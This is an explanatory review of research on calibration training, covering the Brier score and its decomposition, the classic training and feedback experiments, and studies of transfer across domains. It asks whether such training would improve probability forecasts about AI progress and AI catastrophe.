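# Calibration training and whether it carries over to forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

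## What calibration is and what would count as transfer

Calibration training is practice in stating probabilities that match how often one is right. A trainee answers a set of questions, estimates the probability that each answer is right, and then compares her estimates with the share of answers that were right. She is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers she gave an 80% probability were right. Most training uses general-knowledge quizzes because trainers already have the answers and can give feedback within minutes.

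People wanted forecasts to include numerical probabilities before calibration training existed. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, cites W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, who in 1906 wanted every weather prediction to carry a number for its likelihood. Forecasts about artificial intelligence now often include such a number, for example a 60% chance that a system will pass a certain test by 2030, or a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. An afternoon of quiz practice would be a very easy way to make these numbers more trustworthy, if it worked. Whether it does is a question of transfer, the psychologists' word for improvement on a task outside the training.

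### Calibration and discrimination

Take 100 events, half of which happen, and two people who forecast all of them.

| Forecaster | Probability stated | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Bold | 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Bold | 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because she said 50% every time and half the events happened. But her forecasts are useless because they don't indicate which half would happen. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. That figure holds up over the years, but it doesn't help any parent predict their own baby's sex.

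The bold forecaster is miscalibrated because he is overconfident. Only 80% of the events he gave a 90% chance happened, while 20% of the events he gave a 10% chance did. If 95% of his 90% events had happened, he would have been underconfident. He still mostly gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, an ability called discrimination. Meteorologists tend to call calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

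Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, a person who gives 70% to a statement that proves false has not necessarily made a mistake, but if she gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, her probabilities are too high. The same check works for quantities. Suppose someone estimates the populations of many countries, giving a range she is 98% sure of for each. About one range in fifty should miss the true figure. If far more miss, her ranges are too narrow, which is also overconfidence.

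### The Brier score and its three parts

To compare forecasters one needs a single figure for accuracy, and the usual one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2, double those in common use today.

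Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, her expected score is 0.30, and if she retreats to 50%, her score is 0.25 whether or not it rains. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the property as the reason to use such rules.

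The score alone does not tell a forecaster what she is doing wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart. One first sorts the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability, and then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

Miscalibration is (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)², where fₖ is the stated probability for group k, oₖ is the share of the group's events that happened, and nₖ is the number of forecasts in the group. Discrimination is (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)², where ō is the share of all the events that happened, so it grows as the groups' shares move away from the overall share. Outcome uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), which forecasters can't change. It equals the score of someone who gives every event the probability ō.

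For the bold forecaster, miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01, since he is off by ten points in both groups. Discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09, because 80% and 20% are both thirty points from the overall 50%. Outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. His score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the cautious forecaster. If calibration training worked perfectly, he would say 80% where he used to say 90%, and 20% where he used to say 10%. His miscalibration would drop to zero and his score to 0.16, the best he could reach through this kind of training. If he instead studied the subject until the events he gave 90% happened nine times in ten and those he gave 10% happened one time in ten, his score would be 0.09.

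| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 80% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| The same person after perfect calibration training | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% or 0%, right 60% of the time | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

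The last row shows how much poor calibration can hurt a score. Someone who is always certain but little better than a coin scores far worse than someone who always says 50%. Calibration training could improve the overconfident person's score from 0.40 to 0.24, and it has the most to offer people like this, who are very sure but know little. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) accordingly counts a forecast as useful only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration.

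Real forecasters usually fall between these cases, and calibration is often the smaller part of their accuracy. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, measured both parts for four forecasting systems on 76 geopolitical questions. On Brier's original scale, discrimination was between 0.55 and 0.61 and miscalibration between 0.14 and 0.20. Perfect calibration would have removed somewhat less than half of the total score for three of the systems and slightly more than half for the fourth. With so few questions, chance affects both figures, and when the topics are mixed, the split also depends on how the analyst groups the answers.

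Other people can also correct a forecaster's miscalibration. If the record shows that events the forecaster gives a 90% chance happen 80% of the time, a reader can replace 90% with 80%. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the miscalibration term can be calculated as the improvement in the score from such a correction. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that no such correction can add discrimination. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that, to make the correction, one would have to be quite confident that real-world questions are as difficult as those used to measure the person's calibration. A trainee who applies a habit from a quiz to another problem relies on the same match in difficulty.

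### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the old one. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car model designed much like earlier ones. Transfer is far when the two tasks look remote from each other, as when a chess player applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment. They say that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions without an exact measure. Learning one thing can also make people worse at another, which they call negative transfer. For example, people who learn a new language often carry over the word order of their own.

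Calibration training could also cause negative transfer, making forecasts on a new subject worse. Suppose quiz practice has taught the bold forecaster only to say 80% whenever he feels like saying 90%. This is a confidence shift, a general lowering of stated confidence without any better sense of which answers are right. The habit improves his score by 0.01 on a subject where his 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time, but worsens it by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.10, on a subject where they already come true 90% of the time. So a trainee who sounds more modest about AI has not necessarily shown transfer. To test for it, we would need to compare her probabilities with the outcomes, and her record with that of similar people who had no training.

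Skills seem to transfer in two ways, which Perkins and Salomon call the low road and the high road. On the low road, a familiar-looking situation triggers a well-practised response, as when a car driver finds she can more or less drive a rented truck. The high road takes effort because the learner has to work out the general principle and look for places where it applies. A second quiz in the same format might well trigger the habits learned on the first, but a trainee making a forecast about AI would probably need the high road. She would have to remember, say, that she is wrong one time in five when she feels nearly certain, and recognise that this matters for a problem that looks nothing like a quiz.

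Psychology gives little reason to assume far transfer. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) conclude from pooled research on memory exercises, video games and music lessons that near transfer is real but far transfer is about nil. Those programmes aimed to improve general mental ability, which is much broader than calibration, so their failure is a reason for caution but doesn't settle whether calibration training transfers.

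There may be no single answer to whether training transfers. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of unresolved argument about far transfer to researchers comparing unlike cases. It classifies transfer along nine dimensions, including the field of knowledge, the time between learning and use, and the purpose the skill serves, and it rejects any single figure for the size of far transfer. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, draw a simpler distinction between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. They call a learning environment "kind" when the two match closely.

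### From a quiz to a question about AI

Quiz questions are a poor match for questions about AI in several ways. One quiz item in Lichtenstein and colleagues asks whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The trainee picks an answer and says how sure she is, from 50% to 100%. Two invented questions about AI serve as a comparison. The first is whether an AI system will score above 90% on a certain benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems) by the end of next year. The second is whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity before 2100.

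The first difference is the subject. A person can judge fairly well how much she knows about drinks but poorly how much she knows about machine learning, where she may not recognise what she is missing.

The absinthe question also has an answer already, so the trainee only has to judge how reliable her memory is. The benchmark result does not exist yet and depends on what engineers try, what investors fund and some luck, so the forecaster has to reason about causes as well as her own ignorance.

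The questions also differ in horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The horizon is minutes or less for a quiz, about a year for the benchmark question, and most of a lifetime for the last question. A longer horizon leaves more room for events that nobody thought of. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) counts ten years or more as long-range and adds that people often word such forecasts too loosely to score.

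Feedback tends to become scarcer as the forecast horizon grows, but it also depends on how many forecasts a person makes, which could be one or a thousand at a one-year horizon. Miscalibration is hard to detect from a few forecasts. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time still has more than a one-in-three chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, and so noticing nothing wrong. With a hundred forecasts, the chance of getting at least 90 right is below 1%. A quiz can supply a hundred in an afternoon, along with performance feedback, which tells the trainee about her pattern of errors ("your 90% answers are right 70% of the time"). Outside the quiz she would have to keep the tally herself, and Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as saying that people do not naturally group events by the probability they assigned to them.

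Quiz questions also differ from questions about AI catastrophe in how rare the events may be. In a two-option quiz, the trainee never states a probability below 50%, so she gets no practice with the probabilities in dispute for an AI catastrophe, which may be 10%, 1% or a small fraction of 1%. Ordinary scores also barely separate good forecasters from bad ones when probabilities are that low.

The last question is whether past frequencies apply. Brier advised weather forecasters with no skill to state the base rate, meaning how often it has rained on such days before. A quiz-taker can use her own record on earlier questions in a similar way. For the benchmark, there may be a few years of scores on comparable tests, which help if progress continues at roughly the same pace. The catastrophe has no earlier cases to count, so the forecaster has to choose a comparison, perhaps with past technologies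 or the extinction of species, and her answer depends heavily on that choice.

Researchers can test these differences roughly one at a time. A quiz about the history of AI changes little besides the subject. Forecasting next week's football results introduces future events but keeps the feedback quick. Asking the same benchmark question for one month ahead and for five years ahead shows the effect of the time horizon. Calibration might carry over to a new subject but not to a ten-year forecast, and even if it carried over when each change was made alone, it could fail on a question that combines them all.

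The forecasters cited in debates about AI have had very different preparation for forecasting. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject but may or may not have a good record as forecasters. Superforecasters are people whom the organisers of forecasting tournaments selected for top accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within about a year. A community forecast combines the probabilities entered by users of a website such as Metaculus, where anyone can make a forecast. AI systems, chiefly language models, now produce forecasts too, including forecasts about AI.

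## What calibration training changes in the people who take it

### A typical course

Calibration courses usually combine practice questions, feedback and a few mental exercises. One example is Calibrated Probability Assessments, an online course from consultant Douglas Hubbard's firm, Hubbard Decision Research. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes it module by module. The course takes three to four hours and includes six tests, with 100 true/false questions and 100 questions that ask for a range in total.

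On a true/false question, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, the trainee picks an answer and states her confidence. On a range question, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, she gives a lower and an upper limit that she should be 90% sure contain the true year. After each test she sees the correct answers and how she did, for example that her confidence implied 17 right answers out of 20 but she got 13.

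The course then teaches the equivalent bet test, which helps people find out how sure they are. Suppose a trainee says she is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000: betting that her answer is right, or spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. She repeats this until she has no preference. For a 90% range, she tests each limit separately against a wheel that pays out 95% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance of a miss at each end.

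The next step is the premortem, an exercise from the psychologist Gary Klein. The trainee assumes that her answer is wrong, explains how that could have happened, and revises it. If she has estimated the population of Toronto, she may realise that she hardly knows the city and widen her range. Finally, she adjusts her answers based on the feedback. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, whose author attended one of Hubbard's webinars, gives the example of a trainee who is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure, and who might start saying 65% instead.

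Some of these steps have better support than others. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research programme for the US Navy in the early 1980s, reviewed the published attempts to reduce overconfidence. Warning people about it, raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions had no effect. Intensive training with personal feedback reduced overconfidence, as did asking people why their preferred answer might be wrong. But in one of the programme's own experiments, people who listed reasons both for and against their answers did no better.

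### Most of the learning follows the first feedback

Hubbard's webinar was essentially a short version of an earlier experiment. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and comprehensive feedback after every session. According to Stone and Opel, each trainee received a calibration graph, a Brier score and a measure of overconfidence, then discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

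Calibration improved considerably after the first round of feedback, but the other ten sessions, with 2,000 more questions, added very little. Discrimination did not improve. In a second experiment Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cut the training to three sessions and saw the same pattern.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested the trainees on other tasks that involved judging probabilities. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others, even though all of them were similar to the training task and were done in the same laboratory soon after practice. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why these people needed no help, or why the training carried over to some tasks and not to others.

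The speed of the learning suggests that people absorbed a single fact, such as "you are too sure of yourself", rather than a skill, which would improve gradually with practice. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* similarly reports that once people predicting inflation had learned of their bias from feedback, repeating the feedback brought no further benefit. In one experiment, feedback also made the forecasts more erratic, which cancelled the benefit.

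### What a ten-point cut does

There are two main explanations for why trained people do better on a quiz. They may have become better at self-monitoring, which means telling the answers they know from those they only half know. Or they may now state lower confidence on every answer, which is a confidence shift.

Suppose a trainee responds to the feedback by lowering their confidence in every answer by ten percentage points. The table shows the effect on two sets of answers, each 80% correct.

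| Confidence before | Share right | Confidence after | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | falls from 0.01 to 0 | falls from 0.17 to 0.16 |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | rises from 0.01 to 0.04 | rises from 0.17 to 0.20 |

The underconfident answers worsen by three times as much as the overconfident ones improve. Someone who had become better at self-monitoring would lower the 90% answers and raise the 70% ones.

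Most people are overconfident on a hard quiz, so their calibration should improve whether training teaches them to tell knowledge from guesses or only leads them to lower their confidence in every answer by the same amount. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at cases where people start out underconfident, or check whether trained people notice which questions are hard. They can also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination should improve if people get better at telling knowledge from guesses, but an equal cut to every answer leaves it unchanged.

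### The 1980 trainees some months later

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had trained 24 people, and 16 of them agreed to take another test. Ten had done three sessions and returned after three to six months. The other six had done all eleven sessions and returned after a year. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) compared these 16 with untrained people and with eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Everyone answered 500 questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first. The researchers dropped the results of one trained and one untrained person who had misread some of the instructions.

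| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence (minus means underconfidence) | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Miscalibration | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

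The trained group was less than half as miscalibrated as the untrained group, so some of what they learned seems to have lasted for months. They claimed certainty much less often, and were nearly always right when they did.

The last row is less encouraging, because trained people were no better than untrained people at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had sorted the questions into an easy half and a hard half using the facts themselves. Comparing the populations of two cities, for example, is easier when one has ten times as many people as the other. People got about 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, so ideally their confidence would also have been about 24 points higher on the easy half. Sensitivity is the rise in a person's confidence from the hard half to the easy half, divided by the rise in their accuracy. The trained group's sensitivity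 was 0.30, so their confidence rose by only about seven points. The small difference in sensitivity between the two groups could easily be chance.

A person with low sensitivity can be well calibrated on average at only one level of difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that level at about 78% right for the untrained group and 63% for the trained group. The trained group got 67% right in the last round of training, almost the same as on the later test. As Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admit, the trained group may have looked better calibrated only because the test questions happened to be about as hard as the ones they had practised on.

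All eight experts were underconfident overall, apparently because they were determined to avoid the overconfidence they had spent years studying. Perceptronics later described this as a "technical correction" to their average confidence and reported that they were no more sensitive to difficulty than anyone else. But in the original figures, the experts' sensitivity was 0.60, clearly higher than that of both other groups. This is the best sign in these experiments that people can improve their self-monitoring. However, nobody measured the experts before they took up the subject, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that they didn't know how the experts had done so well.

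The comparison has other weaknesses. The groups were small, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random. They also asked the trained people and the experts, but not the untrained group, to be as well calibrated as possible.

### Feedback or a lecture

Stone and Opel separated the effect of feedback from that of learning the subject. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half easy, judging by how other students had done on them.

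Researchers then randomly assigned the students to three groups. In one group, a researcher spent a few minutes with each student, explaining a graph of the student's calibration and advising against answers of 0% or 100% without good grounds. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise each period, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged another 100 slides.

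| | Feedback (29) | Lecture (30) | Neither (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 18.8 → 16.8 points |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 4.9 → 2.3 points |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

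Feedback reduced students' overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination, as we would expect if it only shifted their confidence. It lowered confidence by a similar amount on both kinds of slide. This helped on the hard slides, but it left the students slightly underconfident on the easy ones, where they had been only slightly overconfident. The effect was clearly larger than the change in the untrained group only on the hard slides. Stone and Opel found that most of the improvement came from a change in which probabilities the students used. After feedback, they rarely answered 0% or 100% and mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. Any particular probability they gave was barely more reliable than the same number from anyone else.

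The lecture had nearly the opposite effect. Students' accuracy on the hard slides rose from 57% to 71%, and their discrimination improved, but their confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy. On the easy slides, their overconfidence almost tripled. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer's clear-cut rules made the students think they had learned more than they had. They compare this with a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and students read more and more about one patient and became much more confident, but hardly more accurate, in their judgments of him.

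The lecture still improved overall accuracy at least as much as feedback did. On the hard slides, it cut the average Brier score from 0.287 to 0.233, while feedback cut it from 0.293 to 0.259. Forecasters who want to be accurate therefore have good reason to study the subject, but they also need to check their answers. People who follow AI closely and rarely score their own forecasts may be in a similar position to the students who heard the lecture.

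### Seventy intelligence analysts

Most participants in these experiments were students or volunteers, but Kelly and Mandel tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who estimate probabilities for a living. Kelly and Mandel had no financial ties to Hubbard's firm. They chose his course because one of the agencies involved already used it and wanted to know whether it worked. About a week before the course and, on average, two days after it, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and 20 range questions about the populations of large cities. The course used the same question formats but covered a much wider mix of subjects.

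The analysts were supposed to be 90% sure of each range. The published averages imply that only about 40% of their ranges contained the true population before the course, and roughly 70% did afterwards. They were still overconfident, but their overconfidence had fallen by 1.17 standard deviations, which is a large drop.

On the true/false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and significantly more underconfident afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a difference that may be due to chance, but their confidence fell by more.

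After the course, people in Kelly and Mandel's study gave ranges that were too narrow and true/false answers that were too cautious. These opposite errors nearly cancelled out when the two tasks were averaged. Average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, which on its own would have made the course seem almost perfect. Kelly and Mandel point out that researchers would have judged the course a great success if they had used only range questions, and harmful if they had used only true/false questions.

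Kelly and Mandel also checked whether the analysts who improved most on one task also improved most on the other. Better self-monitoring should help with both, since both sets of questions drew on the same knowledge of city populations. The correlations were −0.06 for miscalibration and −0.10 for overconfidence, which could easily be chance. They conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence without improving their judgment of what they knew.

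But the correlations also count against a simple drop in general confidence. If that were the only change, the analysts who lowered their true/false confidence most should also have widened their ranges most, and they didn't. With only 20 questions of each kind, chance could have hidden a real link, but the analysts may well have learned to widen their ranges and to lower their percentages as two separate habits. The course explicitly teaches the first by telling trainees to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them down.

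Its other lessons also encourage lower confidence. The course discusses overconfidence far more than underconfidence and includes several warnings that trainees will probably be overconfident, especially at first. In the premortem, trainees consider only why they might be wrong. A more balanced course might have a different effect, but Kelly and Mandel did not examine any other courses.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement in the ranges may have come from taking the test a second time. Practice is less likely to explain the growing underconfidence. The analysts were also an unusual group. Earlier research had found underconfidence in more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, perhaps because analysts get blamed when they sound too sure and turn out wrong. People in other jobs might start out overconfident on both kinds of question and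 benefit from training on both.

### Hubbard's claims

Hubbard is much more positive about the course. He reports that his firm has trained more than 1,000 people since 2001, and that 80% of them reached perfect calibration on trivia questions after a few hours. He also says the training predicts later success in real forecasting, citing his own data and at least one non-randomized controlled trial.

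Kelly and Mandel's results make the first claim hard to accept as it stands. Their analysts' ranges were still clearly too narrow a couple of days after the course. The course's own tests are also too short to establish perfect calibration. The course tells trainees they are not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores on 20 true/false questions differ by more than two points. Someone who always claims 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time still has about a 63% chance of passing, and a trainee who takes several tests has several chances to pass.

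The lack of random assignment is a serious problem for the second claim, which is about transfer. People who do well on a course, or who choose to take one, may already have been more careful forecasters. Even if Hubbard is right that they go on to forecast better, that wouldn't show that the course was the reason.

### Feedback without a trainer

In the 1980 experiments and in Stone and Opel's, a researcher sat down with each person and explained the results. Automatic feedback from an app would be far cheaper. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested whether such feedback is enough, in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two cities had more people and stated their confidence. A control group got no feedback. An outcome-feedback group learned after each question whether they were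 right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A performance-feedback group got the same information plus a score for each answer and, after each block, a report on whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall.

Greenberg designed the score to make intuitive sense to people in training and described it in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018). Neither kind of feedback improved calibration in either experiment. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to consider evidence against their own views, were better calibrated throughout, but they didn't improve more than others.

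It's unclear why feedback failed here when it had worked before. Martin and Mandel note that the successful methods usually involved intensive sessions with experienced trainers. Or the earlier trainees may have benefited mainly from clear advice. Stone and Opel's researcher told students which answers to avoid and had them repeat the advice, which they then followed, whereas Martin and Mandel's participants had to work out for themselves what to change.

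Calibration training through an app can sometimes help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) found modest gains among business students who forecast college football results. They compared students matched on their characteristics, which is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's experiments provide.

### A confidence shift that sometimes helps

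The confidence shift explains most of these results better than improved self-monitoring does, including how quickly people learn, the lack of any gain in discrimination, and the analysts' growing underconfidence. Evidence from medicine fits too. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared 34 trainee doctors who got feedback with 35 who did not. Feedback had no effect on their calibration overall. The two groups were nearly equally confident on cases they had diagnosed wrongly, but the feedback group was noticeably less confident on cases they had diagnosed correctly, where their confidence was warranted. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

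Some psychologists use calibration feedback just to lower people's confidence. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of blackjack players, used about a minute of personal feedback on a quiz to create a less confident group to compare with others.

Lowering confidence still helps when people are reliably overconfident, and the retest suggests that the effect can last for months, but it is hard to know when the correction applies. Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for individuals and organisations, proposes calibration as the benchmark for any attempt to improve decisions. By that benchmark, training that only lowered confidence in an overconfident group would be a success. A better test would include both easy and hard questions and also measure discrimination.

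Lichtenstein herself, writing with Kadane in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), later suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They show that someone who doesn't learn the outcomes between forecasts can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards those events as independent. Suppose a bank clerk receives 100 notes from one source and thinks there is a 70% chance that all are genuine and a 30% chance that all are fake. She is right to say 70% for each note, yet either all or none will turn out to be genuine. A trainer who looked only at her record would wrongly tell her to change her numbers. Quiz questions about unrelated facts mostly avoid this problem, but forecasts about AI often don't, because many of them depend on how fast the whole field moves.

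Kelly and Mandel advise organisations to find out which way their experts tend to err before buying a course. The Canadian agencies' analysts were already too cautious in their forecasts, so a course that lowers confidence could make those forecasts less informative.

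## From general knowledge to another subject

People who recommend calibration training usually expect it to help with any subject. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that paid for an online training app, called calibration "a very useful skill across a wide variety of domains" and thought people could learn it in a few hours. Few researchers have tested whether the training helps across subjects, although this is easy to test, and most of their experiments are small.

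### Petroleum students and the Nile

Oil companies ask their engineers and geologists for ranges on quantities that nobody can measure yet. One general calibration course would be much cheaper than a separate course for every speciality. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a general course would work, using 54 current and recent students of a petroleum engineering school in Adelaide.

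The students first answered 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. For each, they gave a range they were 80% sure contained the true number. The researchers then split them into two groups with similar scores and emailed one group a feedback document. The document showed each student a graph of her calibration, her standing among the other participants, and her ranges plotted against the true answers. It also gave advice that should lead her to widen her ranges. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum, such as how many times stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal.

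A well-calibrated student would capture the true answer with 16 of 20 ranges, or 80%. The trained group captured it 42% of the time on the first quiz and 59% on the second general quiz, but only about 50% on the petroleum questions. The untrained group stayed at around 50% on all three tests.

The trained students did about eight points better on petroleum than on their own first quiz, which is roughly half of the 17 points they had gained on general knowledge. But their score was very slightly lower than that of the untrained students on the same petroleum questions. The two comparisons differ because the trained group had started a little behind, so its improvement on petroleum only brought it about level.

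Each comparison has a weakness. The before-and-after comparison assumes that the petroleum questions were as hard as the first quiz. The untrained group's steady scores support that assumption, but if the trained group started low partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better the next time even without training. The comparison between groups assumes that both were equally well calibrated at the start, and they may not have been. Comparing how much each group changed would be fairer. The untrained group, if anything, did slightly worse on the petroleum test than on the first quiz, so this comparison suggests some transfer, but the evidence is weak because one group had 25 people and the other 29.

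After forming the groups, the researchers also gave the trained students four questions about the feedback document and moved the two who did badly into the untrained group, because they did not want to lose anyone from a small sample. These two were probably the least attentive students in the trained group, so moving them would make the training look better than it was.

More of the untrained group had also already taken a course that covered calibration (72%, compared with 40% of the trained group). If the course had improved calibration, it would have raised the untrained group's scores and hidden some of the transfer. But students who had taken it were about as overconfident as those who had not, and feedback helped both about equally. Students who had taken the course had learned what calibration is and how people get it wrong, yet their 80% ranges still missed the true answer about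 half the time. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that these students had not practised since.

The experiment was a final-year undergraduate project that had to be completed in one semester, and its petroleum questions had to be simple enough for students in any year. It therefore doesn't show how an experienced engineer would do on technical questions from her job. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was well short of complete.

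### Recognition failure

They attribute this to a failure of recognition, in which someone knows a method that would solve a new problem but doesn't notice that it applies. They take the idea from research on analogies, where people who have just learned to solve one problem often fail to solve another with the same structure until someone hints that the first might help. A petroleum student may think of the Nile question as a quiz and the sandstone question as engineering, and so not apply the lesson about wide ranges to the sandstone question.

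This would fit with Perkins and Salomon's high-road transfer, in which learners have to see for themselves that a principle applies. But the students in Adelaide had unusually strong hints. All three tests asked for 80% ranges in the same format, the last two arrived together, and the feedback document included advice for the remaining tests. It seems at least as likely that some students saw the connection but thought the warning didn't apply to a subject they had studied for years. They would have been wrong, since the untrained group's ranges were about as bad on petroleum as on general knowledge.

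To help explain the gap, Babadimas and colleagues suggest telling some students directly to use their training on the petroleum questions. If the reminder closed the gap, the students had the skill but failed to apply it. If it made no difference, a failure to recognize that the training applied would be the wrong explanation. The result would matter to anyone who takes a quiz course and then forecasts AI progress, because a reminder takes almost no effort, whereas building a new course around AI questions would take a lot of work.

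### Training on several subjects at once

Research on analogies also suggests that people recognise a principle more easily after seeing it in several forms. A trainee who was overconfident on questions about rivers might think she is bad at geography. If she is also overconfident about weights and colours, she has more reason to suspect that she is overconfident in general.

The oldest transfer experiment on calibration used varied training of this kind. Adams and Adams (1961), in *Realism of confidence judgments*, set out a way to measure calibration, which they called realism, on tasks as different as perception, movement and recall. In the experiment, as Lichtenstein and colleagues describe it, people spent the first day judging what percentage of the dots in a display were blue. On the second and fourth days they judged whether 250 general statements were true, and on the third they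 lifted weights blindfolded. Eight people received feedback on their calibration throughout, and eight did not. On the fifth day everyone did a new task, judging whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated.

The eight trained people were significantly better calibrated on the word pairs than the eight untrained people. According to a summary by Babadimas and colleagues, the gain was smaller than on the tasks the trained people had practised.

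Adams and Adams had used the same word task in 1958 to train people directly, and their results give some idea of how much improvement full transfer would produce. Fourteen people saw graphs and tallies of their calibration after each of five sessions, and the average gap between their stated confidence and their actual success rate shrank by 48%. Six others saw only how many answers they had given, not which were right, and their gap grew by 36%. This increase is a reason to be careful about the transfer result. If people's calibration gets worse over repeated sessions without feedback, the untrained group in the later experiment may have been getting worse too, which would explain some of the difference on day five.

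Even so, this is the most encouraging laboratory result, since lifting weights has almost nothing in common with defining words. But it is based on only 16 people. The measure used also ignores the direction of the error, so we can't tell whether the trained people had a better sense of what they knew or had only learned to choose lower numbers.

### Telling witnesses that they are overconfident

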